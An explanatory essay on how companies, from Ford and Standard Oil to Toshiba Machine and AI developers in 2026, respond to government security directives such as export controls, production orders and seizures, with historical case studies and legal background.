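# Will AI companies follow their home government's security directives when it costs them money?

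## Security directives and the ways a company can respond

Private companies design advanced chips, run data centres and train AI models, so a government that wants to keep these things from a rival, or secure them for its own use, has to work through those companies. It does this through security directives, which are instructions it justifies on grounds of national security. They range from informal requests to orders backed by prison sentences. The government may tell a company to stop selling a profitable product to foreign customers, or to make something on which the company expects to earn little or lose money. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers the same day.

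Since the 1940s, companies given security directives have obeyed, bargained, stalled, sued and smuggled. Their choice matters more now that governments rely on companies to control frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The directives usually come from the home government, meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters and main legal exposure. A host government, in another country where the company sells, stores data or employs people, may demand the opposite.

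### Degrees of legal force

A company can refuse a voluntary request without legal penalty, but refusing can have other consequences. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic two weeks before the request, and lawyers at HSF Kramer warned that the threat of sudden controls made it risky for developers to stay out of the government's voluntary review of new models.

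A contract term binds only companies that want the government's business. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that on June 6, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. A supplier can legally reject such terms, but it loses revenue.

A licence condition lets one company do, within limits, something the government otherwise forbids. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department let the company supply Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This was formally an exemption from a licence requirement, but it worked like a conditional licence because the prohibition still applied to everyone the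 exemption didn't cover.

A regulation applies to anyone who does what it describes. Under a rule the Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

The most targeted directive is a binding order to a single named company. US officials often give such orders in an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get a licence for a particular product or customer from then on. Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines, received one in September 2020 about its sales to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, according to the law firm Fenwick. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the same form. A company that disobeys such a letter faces the same penalties as one that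 breaks an export regulation or a licence condition, but only the letter can arrive without warning and restrict one company without restricting its competitors.

### How US export controls work

Most binding directives on AI so far rest on export controls, the rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or persons without a licence. For products with both civilian and military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient, according to the National Law Review. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, US law treats that as an export too, known as a "deemed export".

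A licence is the government's permission for a specified transaction. The company applies and cannot ship the goods until officials decide on the application. A licence requirement can therefore work as a ban even if the government never announces one.

The Entity List is the best-known example. It names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, either for every item under BIS's jurisdiction or for a narrower set. BIS first published it in 1997 to stop goods from reaching weapons programmes, and later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. An American company may still deal with a listed party, but the November 2025 version of BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) describes the usual policy on licence applications as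 a "presumption of denial". It also says that the restrictions do not automatically cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries, but asks exporters to take extra care with them, which leaves much to the exporter's judgement.

BIS's *Penalties* page lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. Under the statute, criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully. Civil fines don't require wilfulness and can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, and other businesses then commit an offence if they take part in its exports. In urgent cases, an official can deny these privileges for up to 180 days without hearing the company first.

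The government does use these powers. In fiscal year 2023, BIS investigations led to 67 convictions and 1,779 months of imprisonment, both records at the time, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That is about 27 months per conviction, although some of those convicted were businesses. In a civil case, Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over shipments to Chinese customers. The penalty was the statutory maximum of twice the value of the shipments, so the sales were worth about $126 million. BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it on condition that the company pays and submits to outside audits, Tom's Hardware reported. For a firm that earns most of its revenue abroad, the suspended denial is a greater threat than the fine.

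### Seven responses

Full compliance, which rarely makes the news, means obeying both the wording and the evident purpose of a directive without objecting publicly.

A company can comply under protest, obeying the directive while saying openly that it is wrong. Anthropic did this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which announced in a single paragraph that the company was removing both models and that it disagreed with the reason for removing them.

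Compliance to the letter means obeying the exact wording of a rule while keeping as much of the restricted business as the wording allows. From 2009, BIS took the position that renting out computing power was not an export. US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting time on a controlled chip to a Chinese company that could not buy one. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position up to November 2026, when BIS narrowed it. This kind of conduct is lawful, but it can defeat a rule's purpose about as thoroughly as smuggling would.

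A company can also lobby to change the directive by persuading officials, legislators or the public, or it can delay obeying by insisting on procedure, asking for clarification or working slowly. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein found both responses among technology companies facing surveillance requests. In the summary of his article on Lawfare, he describes firms that replace voluntary cooperation with "minimal compliance and aggressive litigation", design products that are harder to search, and rally public opinion against surveillance.

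Evasion means breaking a rule and concealing the breach. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, admitted in a settlement with BIS that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to parties on the Entity List, including a military university that develops supercomputers. A company can also refuse openly. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", which bars a supplier from some or all defence work.

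A company that sues over a directive but obeys it while the case runs is complying under protest. If it does not obey until a court rules, it is refusing, or perhaps only delaying when it expects to lose.

Compliance to the letter can be just as hard to tell from a plain violation, because the regulator may draw the line years after a company has acted in the belief that it was complying. Applied Materials had shipped machines to China that its subsidiary assembled in South Korea. Customs law treats a product as originating in the country where it was last substantially transformed. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials*, BIS refused to apply that test and offered no clear standard in its place.

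A company can also comply, protest and lobby at the same time. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 as the government had asked, but its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, objected to making such a process "the long-term default", and the company was working with the administration on the framework for later releases. A company's response can also change from one directive to the next. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February and obeyed the Commerce Department's binding order in June. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter on surveillance, argues that responses vary between companies and over time, and that asking whether technology firms on the whole assist or resist the government misses the incentives behind each decision.

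### Willingness and ability

All seven responses assume that the company can do what the government wants, but often it cannot, or cannot in time. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut out foreign nationals, according to HSF Kramer, and the company had no way to tell them apart from Americans. It therefore shut out everybody, which cost it more than the wording of the order required. It later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' nationality, which suggests that a company can build the ability to comply if it has some warning. Even a chip seller that screens its buyers honestly may lose control of its goods through diversion, in which someone passes legally sold products on to a forbidden buyer or country.

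How a company can respond to a directive depends largely on technical design choices it made long before. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled that American search warrants did not reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft kept each customer's data in a centre near that customer, so its staff could easily tell which data fell under the ruling. Google and Facebook moved data continually around a worldwide network and could not sort it as easily. *Cooperation or Resistance?* offers this as one reason why Microsoft brought the case rather than Google or Facebook, since Microsoft knew it could follow the rule it was asking for.

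A company's inability to comply can also be its own choice. If it encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, it cannot hand them over either, and it may have encrypted them for that reason. When a company says it cannot comply, it helps to know whether the obstacle existed before the government asked and how much removing it would cost.

Governments also affect how able companies are to comply. A compliance officer who cannot get an answer from the regulator has to guess. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) describes a Commerce Department that has turned towards enforcement and engages less with industry. Under those conditions, some violations will come from confusion, and heavier fines will do little to prevent them.

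### What the record leaves out

The known cases underrepresent quiet obedience, which tends to stay secret, sometimes because the directive itself is secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government does not publish its "is informed" letters. Outsiders therefore usually see neither the order nor the sales that a company gave up. Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of international cables for about thirty years after the Second World War, without any legal basis, before a Senate committee exposed the arrangement in 1976.

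Successful evasion also goes unseen. Nobody has a good count of undetected export violations, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the hidden share of a related offence. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusual scrutiny, and frauds that had begun earlier became more likely to surface there than at other companies. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than the rest, the gap between the two groups shows how much fraud ordinarily goes unnoticed. On that assumption, the paper estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The true share is probably lower, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some cases.

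The figure for securities fraud does not carry over directly to smuggling. Fraud leaves traces in accounts that auditors examine every year, whereas a diverted chip may sit in a foreign warehouse that no American official ever visits. Export violations are therefore probably harder to detect, though this is a guess.

One of the two gaps hides obedience and the other hides disobedience, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The visible cases are mostly public protest, litigation and failed evasion. They can show how companies behave under particular pressures, including how they weigh the profit from disobeying against the chance and size of a penalty, but they are a poor basis for estimating what percentage of companies obey.

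Comparing episodes from different decades requires five facts about each: the directive, its legal force, the cost of obeying, the company's response, and how that response became known. The cost figure needs care because it often comes from the company, which has a reason to overstate it. How the response became known is the easiest fact to neglect, but it gives the best clue to how many similar cases may be missing. Anthropic announced the Fable 5 order within hours, and a US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). AT&T's help to the National Security Agency after September 2001 became public only when one of the company's own engineers came forward.

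## Wartime production and emergency powers, 1940 to 2020

### The slow turn to arms

In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 military aircraft. Congress voted $400 million in June for 4,000 planes, but seven weeks later the secretary of war testified that only 33 were under contract. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen, 1944), an official history for the War Production Board, the agency that later directed the war economy, gives these figures. At first the government could do little more than ask manufacturers to cooperate. A law of September 1940 let the president place compulsory orders and take over plants that refused them, but he hardly used it against reluctant manufacturers before the United States entered the war.

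Manufacturers had commercial reasons to hold back. EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II* reports that many expected the Depression to return after the war and thought new arms plants a risky, short-term investment. It adds that civilian sales were rising, and car executives feared losing customers if they switched factories to military machinery. Time magazine recalled Hog Island, a First World War shipyard that was useless by 1923, and asked why shareholders of the carmaker Packard should "take the rap" for $30 million of equipment to build aircraft engines if peace then destroyed the market.

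Tax law added to the risk. A company could deduct only about 5% of a factory's cost from its taxable income each year. If the factory became useless, the company could deduct the rest when it abandoned the building, but by then it might have little profit to tax. Manufacturers wanted to deduct the full cost during the emergency, while profits were high. In October 1940 Congress let them deduct the cost of defence plants at 20% a year for five years.

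For a $30 million plant, the yearly deduction rose from $1.5 million to $6 million. Time calculated that by 1941 a highly profitable company such as Chrysler owed 62 cents in tax on its last dollar of profit. At that rate, the new deduction saved the company $3.7 million a year, compared with $0.9 million under the old one. Within five years, the Treasury had in effect paid more than half the cost of a plant that the company kept.

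Contracts also became safer for companies. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repaid what the company spent and added a fee agreed in advance, so a company could hardly lose money on a weapon it had never built. Where companies still would not invest, the government built the factory and leased it to them. Allen writes that officials assumed in 1940 that private capital would pay for the expansion, but public money came to dominate. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* quotes an executive of the Defense Plant Corporation, the federal body that financed many of these plants, who put its spending at more than $11 billion. That money paid for every synthetic rubber and magnesium plant in the programme.

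None of this gave carmakers a reason to stop making cars, and they made more than three million in 1941. That year William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led the defence production effort, announced an "initial" cut of about 20%. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of the car industry's conversion to war production, lists the government's lack of authority among the main obstacles. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt replaced Knudsen's agency with the War Production Board, which ordered an end to civilian car production. The last cars left the assembly lines in February. Because the order bound every carmaker at once, none lost customers to a competitor by obeying.

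Over four years American industry produced 296,000 aircraft, 102,000 tanks, 372,000 artillery pieces and 87,620 naval vessels, most of them small. The Naval History and Heritage Command puts the cost of the mobilization at $183 billion.

### Profit or compulsion

Historians disagree about what made companies produce all this. Paul Koistinen, in *Arsenal of World War II* (2004), describes an alliance of large corporations and the armed forces that ran mobilization largely on business's terms. Executives on leave from their companies, some paid a token dollar a year by the government, staffed the agencies that set production policy, and the largest companies won most of the contracts. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary in August 1940 that a capitalist country preparing for war has to let business make money out of it.

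Mark Wilson rejects such an alliance and argues that the state played a much larger part. He found antagonism as well as cooperation in business and military records, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017). The government owned many of the new factories, regulated prices and profits, and took over some plants whose managers defied it. Companies resented the regulation and responded with a publicity campaign that promoted their contribution and dismissed the government's. If Wilson is right about that campaign, the companies' stories of willing service are poor evidence of why they cooperated.

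In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economist Alexander Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as companies switched abruptly to unfamiliar products and were interrupted by shortages and hoarding. By his figures, the output came from enormous quantities of labour, material and public money. This undercuts the idea that private enterprise was miraculously efficient, but it doesn't show whether the government had to force companies to do war work.

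The order of events suggests that good terms were enough to persuade companies to add arms work to what they already did, but that the government had to order carmakers to give up their profitable civilian business. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits much of the success of aircraft production to the expansion of 1940 and 1941, when the government still relied mainly on inducements.

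### Ford, Standard Oil and the war in Europe

In June 1940 the US government was negotiating with the Ford Motor Company to build the Merlin, the Rolls-Royce engine that powered Britain's Spitfire and Hurricane fighters. Edsel Ford, the company's president, tentatively agreed to make 6,000 engines for Britain and 3,000 for the United States, according to Time's *Ford's Rolls-Royces*. His father Henry, who controlled the company, then overruled him. A British minister told Parliament that Henry Ford would make engines "solely for the defence of the United States" (Hansard, 1940). The government's request had no legal force, and the company's only penalty was losing the American part of the order.

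A commercial motive for Ford's refusal is hard to find. When Packard took on an initial order of 6,000 engines, Britain was prepared to pay for the new plant and provide the machine tools, according to Aircraft Production's *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943). Ford would therefore probably have risked little capital. It was also willing to make aircraft engines. Time reported that Ford soon broke ground in Detroit on an $11 million plant to build them for US defence, before it had the contract.

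Time attributed the refusal to Henry Ford's opposition to American involvement in the war, and this explanation fits the facts best. The company might have wanted to protect its German subsidiary, but this is a less likely motive. *Aero Engines* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1940) reported that Ford's British affiliate already had a contract to make Rolls-Royce engines for the British government, which would have offended Berlin just as much. Henry Ford could turn away profitable work on principle because he didn't have to answer to outside shareholders.

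Standard Oil of New Jersey, a forerunner of ExxonMobil, signed private agreements in 1929 and 1930 with IG Farben, Germany's dominant chemical company, to develop new chemical processes jointly and on equal terms through a jointly owned company, Jasco. The agreements, set out in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, also covered synthetic rubber. By 1938 the Nazi government was withholding the German version, buna, from the United States for military reasons, and Standard waited for Farben's consent. "Until we have permission," its executive Frank Howard wrote that year, "there is absolutely nothing we can do". The New Republic quotes the letter, along with testimony that Standard meanwhile sent Farben information about butyl, a synthetic rubber that Standard's own chemists had developed.

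In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied most American rubber, and the weakness of the synthetic industry became a scandal. That March Standard settled a federal antitrust case through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The company and its co-defendants paid $50,000 in fines and opened their synthetic rubber patents to other manufacturers, free of royalties during the war. Thurman Arnold, the government's chief antitrust lawyer, then presented the evidence to a Senate committee led by Harry Truman, who shouted "Treason!", according to Time's *Dinner-Table Treason*. The committee's report in May was milder. According to *America's Sixty Families and the Nazis* (Preis, 1942), a hostile article in a Trotskyist journal, the report said that company officials had "hampered the development of synthetic rubber in the United States" but called them "personally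 patriotic men".

Standard's defenders can point out that German chemists had invented most of this technology. The Polymer Science Learning Center credits the agreements with bringing it to America. A Nuremberg opinion reproduced by the Mazal Library describes such contracts as common among large companies and attributes any fault to patent law. Standard also broke no American security directive, since none required it to develop rubber in 1938. But Farben was under government instructions, and through its contract with Standard those instructions also held back an American industry.

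### German industry under Nazi rule

The Nazi state could punish a disobedient company almost at will. Yet Buchheim and Scherner argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) that firms kept "ample scope" to plan their own production and investment. Even for war projects, they write, the regime generally offered firms a choice of contracts instead of forcing them to comply, partly because it believed private property encouraged efficiency.

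Bauerkämper (2022), in *Fascism and Capitalism*, describes several cases that fit this argument. Synthetic petrol cost too much to compete with ordinary fuel, so in December 1933 the regime guaranteed producers such as IG Farben a price and a buyer in return for a ceiling on profits. Most coal companies in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, turned down similar opportunities because they feared debt and surplus capacity. The Ruhr coal companies built only two synthetic petrol plants, which supplied 12% of Germany's fuel. Ruhr steelmakers refused to smelt low-grade ore from the Salzgitter field because they would have needed far more furnace capacity and coke.

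The historian Peter Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, objects that this leaves out the threats behind the offers. In 1937 Hermann Göring, who was in charge of preparing the economy for war, overcame the steelmakers' resistance by threatening to use economic sabotage laws against their leaders. The state effectively took over the Salzgitter ore fields and founded a steel company named after Göring. Private steelmakers had to buy the new company's output and a minority stake in it. In 1934 the regime had already forced brown coal producers to finance a synthetic fuel company.

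Buchheim and Scherner argue that executives did not take threats of nationalization seriously, and that the regime seldom used such methods after 1936 or 1937. Hayes replies that by then the regime seldom needed to. He cites a memorandum of a private meeting of industrialists in October 1938. Its author, probably the chairman of the steel company Vereinigte Stahlwerke, wrote that expropriation would be unavoidable if the industrialists gave the state reason to call their performance unsatisfactory.

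Executives usually worried more about competitors than about expropriation. When IG Farben was slow to expand its production of synthetic fibres, the Nazi regime set up five regional firms to compete with it. Companies could legally refuse a contract, but they could lose their market to competitors if they did.

Hayes also criticizes Buchheim and Scherner for looking only at projects that the state wanted. In early 1939 the chemical company Degussa asked for building permits and materials for two new plants, one for sodium and one for hydrogen peroxide. An official refused them for three years and favoured Degussa's competitors, and the company concluded that it had lost its lead in both products. With dividends capped and materials rationed, a company that declined a state contract could not simply invest its money elsewhere.

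Fear explains only part of what companies did. Hayes argues that IG Farben expected synthetic rubber to be profitable in the long run, but that it would not have built as fast as the regime demanded, or put a factory at Auschwitz, if it had not feared losing its monopoly. According to Priemel's 2026 review of Hayes's later book, *Profits & Persecution*, employers also asked for more forced labourers than the regime could supply. Priemel considers Buchheim and Scherner's results compatible with Hayes's findings. Hayes has the stronger evidence on large companies' motives, because he quotes executives' letters and minutes. He accepts that smaller firms may have had more of the freedom that Buchheim and Scherner describe.

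### Seizure and its limits

The US government could also take over a company that defied it, though it needed legal authority and courts could review the seizure. In a typical wartime seizure, an official took formal charge, left most managers and workers in place, imposed the disputed terms and later returned the business.

The best-known target was Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company that made no weapons. It refused a War Labor Board order to extend its contract with a union. Roosevelt ordered the seizure of its Chicago operations in April 1944, and soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office in front of press photographers. Avery continued to defy the board, and in December Roosevelt seized stores in several other cities. The dispute was more about control than money, since Avery objected above all to a clause that kept union members in the union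 for the life of the contract.

The legality of the seizure remained unclear. The wartime statute covered plants and facilities that the war effort needed, and in January 1945 a federal judge held that it did not apply to a retailer. An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot after the government returned the property.

The Court set a firmer limit during the Korean War. Steel companies would not raise wages unless the government let them raise prices, and the steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9, 1952. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), President Truman believed that a stoppage would immediately endanger national defence because almost all weapons contained steel. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued,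 and the Court ruled for them six to three.

Two statutes allowed the president to take private property for defence under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to stop strikes. The six justices in the majority disagreed about how much power a president has in an emergency. Only Hugo Black and William Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority from the Constitution or a statute, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. The decision blocked Truman but left Congress free to authorize seizures in future. After the ruling, the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

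### The Defense Production Act and 3M's masks

The Defense Production Act of 1950 was one of the two statutes that Truman had not used. Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, but the president can still require a company to accept a government order and fill it before those of other customers. He can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The act also lets the government offer loans, purchases and purchase commitments to companies that expand production, much as it did in 1940. Wilfully disobeying a priority order carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, far less than the 20 years for an export violation.

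Obeying such an order need not cost a company much. It can generally charge its regular price, and the act protects it from damages if it breaks other contracts to comply. Commerce Department rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. This limit is relevant to the Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the act against Anthropic.

On April 2, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act against 3M, an American manufacturer of N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air. The order required 3M to give priority to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The next day, 3M (2020) welcomed the order and said it had already been working with the administration to do so.

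The administration had also asked 3M to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. This was only a request, and the company suggested it might not comply, as JURIST's *3M responds to Trump demand to stop shipping respirators to Canada* (2020) reported. 3M argued that health workers in those countries depended on its masks. It also warned that other governments would retaliate with their own export bans, leaving the United States with fewer respirators, according to FreightWaves.

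3M had an interest in keeping its foreign customers, but the warning was plausible. Some countries had already stopped exports, and 3M had just brought 10 million masks to the United States from its own production in China, the Southeast Missourian reported. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pointed out that his country also sent medical supplies to the United States and that thousands of Canadian nurses crossed the border to work.

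The dispute lasted four days. On April 6 Trump announced that "the 3M saga ends very happily", Fortune (2020) reported. 3M turned down the request and continued exporting to Canada and Latin America, but it agreed to import 166.5 million respirators into the United States over three months, mainly from China. These imports, about 55 million a month, were more than an export ban could have freed, because 3M made only about 35 million a month in the United States at the time.

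Within days the government moved from requests to regulation. FEMA used the act's allocation power to restrict exports of respirators and other protective equipment. It exempted manufacturers that already had continuing export agreements if they distributed at least 80% of their American production in the United States.

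## Cold War export controls and the firms that broke them, 1949 to 2003

### How CoCom worked

The directives of the 1940s were mostly about what companies had to make. During the Cold War, Western governments also restricted what companies could sell and to whom. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It met in Paris and had 16 members by 1987, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987).

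CoCom kept three lists of controlled goods: one for nuclear items, one for weapons, and one for civilian products with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, and again before any country could let a company sell the more sensitive goods as an exception. CoCom did not publish its lists, so exporters relied on their own governments' control lists.

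CoCom had no founding treaty, a staff of about a dozen, and no power to punish governments or companies. Each member licensed and policed its own exporters. In the late 1980s Norway had six officials for this work, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the Kongsberg case, reports that customs officers in member countries were not equipped to examine the machines and in practice checked the exporter's papers.

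This system could penalize a company for asking permission. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. France had exported such presses without consulting CoCom and never admitted it, so CoCom rejected the application.

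Many other companies didn't ask for permission. Wicken reports that after the United States tightened enforcement in 1982, investigators uncovered 2,851 attempted illegal sales by American exporters in little more than two years. The attempted sales were worth $177 million, an average of about $62,000 each.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

A spy ring led by John Walker, a former US Navy officer, told the Soviet Union that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. Wrubel writes that the Soviets then searched the West for machines that could cut quieter propellers. Around 1980 the Soviet trade agency Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker 50.8% owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation.

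In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines to Soviet buyers for about $17 million. Each stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. The machines could move or turn the tool or the workpiece in nine directions, or axes, at once, which let them cut the complex curves of a propeller blade accurately. CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machines that could control more than two axes at once. The buyers insisted that the controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, come from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer.

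Both companies lied on their export papers. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was sending a two-axis model to a power utility in Leningrad. The model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned it. Kongsberg declared a simplified controller that it made for the Eastern market but delivered a version that could run nine axes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, the companies downgraded the machines for shipment, and Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller five-axis machines without Kongsberg for another $10.7 million and called them drilling machines.

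Wicken values Kongsberg's contract at about $2 million, while King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives $10.4 million. Even the smaller sum mattered to the company's computer division, which had rarely made a profit and was in danger of closing. Bernard Green, the British manager who ran its sales to communist countries, said Kongsberg would have lost the order if it had obeyed CoCom's rules. Many European engineers saw those rules as protection for American industry. Norwegian law did not make it a crime to break the rules, only to give the trade ministry false information.

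The Norwegian police later examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and concluded that 112 broke the rules. Wicken is more lenient, because some of the sales dated from before 1976, when CoCom clarified what it prohibited, and many others involved three-axis controllers, which governments usually approved if a company applied. He counts 17 controllers that gave Soviet industry technology beyond what CoCom accepted. On this reading, many of Kongsberg's violations resulted from confusion or carelessness, but the company deceived the ministry about its sales of the most advanced controllers.

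### How the sale came to light

Neither country's licensing officials discovered the fraud from the paperwork. According to the Japanese account, Kazuo Kumagai, who had managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office, demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they pieced the story together from a series of clues.

The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an analyst's personal account, dates the first American intelligence on the sale to early or mid-1986. The United States took its evidence to Japan twice that year, and Japan rejected it both times, the second time using information supplied by Toshiba. MITI had opened its own inquiry, but Toshiba Machine's staff lied and destroyed documents, and the ministry closed the case. Japan investigated seriously only after the story reached American newspapers in March 1987. Police then seized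 company files and employees' diaries, and Toshiba Machine's staff began to confess.

By then the three-year time limit for prosecuting anyone in Japan for selling the machines had expired. In 1988 a Tokyo court instead convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of illegally supplying parts and software after the sale. It fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and suspended both executives' prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

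The administrative penalty was much heavier. MITI barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost the company more than $100 million in exports. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did Toshiba Corporation's president and chairman. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, charged Green with giving false information, and barred those involved from working for Kongsberg again.

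The United States had no legal claim on the companies, since the sale included no American goods. But Toshiba Corporation had about $2.3 billion a year in American sales. Members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of the group's products for two to five years.

IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Xerox and other American companies that depended on Toshiba's products lobbied against the ban. Electronics industry officials told the Los Angeles Times that the likely harm to American business was making Congress reconsider (*Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, 1987). In spring 1988 congressional negotiators agreed to bar Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years, but to bar Toshiba Corporation only from government contracts for the same period. Congress passed the trade bill with sanctions that August.

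Toshiba Corporation maintained that it had not known about its subsidiary's sale. CIA analysts had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company itself had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979, but Japan denied this.

### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

Congress was angry about the damage Toshiba's sale had reportedly done. A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that restoring the American lead would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years. Some American politicians said the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its previous level.

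The naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it highly unlikely that the machines had made the newest Soviet submarines, the Sierra and Akula classes, quieter. Shipyards had launched these submarines by mid-1984, but Kumagai said the machines were not fully tested until that autumn. He also said two of the four machines were in a shipyard that built only surface vessels. The dates alone don't prove Polmar right, because a navy can replace a propeller after launch, but other evidence supports his view. Polmar described Soviet progress in muffling engines and pumps, and Wicken writes that the main source of noise in nuclear submarines was probably their own machinery.

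Soviet factories also had alternatives. Toshiba employees reported seeing propeller machines from Forest Line, a French company, when they installed Toshiba's in 1983. American officials replied that the submarines became quiet only after the Toshiba equipment arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. US authorities later contradicted one another about the timing. The Defense Department also had a reason to emphasize the damage. The CIA analyst recalls that many officials there used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more submarine spending.

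The sale more plausibly affected production. Norwegian and American experts believed that Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, but slowly. With the new machines, they could make good propellers faster and equip more of their roughly 300 submarines. So the sale probably did military harm, though much less than Congress assumed.

### Loral and Hughes

Loral and Hughes, the two American satellite makers, exported advice rather than machines. In the 1990s they launched commercial satellites on China's Long March rockets. In February 1996 a Long March carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral, crashed and killed people in a nearby village. China's launch company blamed a broken wire in the guidance system. Insurers were alarmed, and Western engineers, including some from Loral and Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation.

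Satellite launch rockets share much of their technology with ballistic missiles, so American law required a State Department licence for this kind of help. The engineers did not have one. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, said that an employee had sent the review committee's report to China by mistake and that the company had then informed the State Department, according to The Washington Times (2002). FlightGlobal reports that someone had removed sensitive material from the report before it was sent. Such a mistake could explain why the report reached China, but not why the engineers did the review without a licence.

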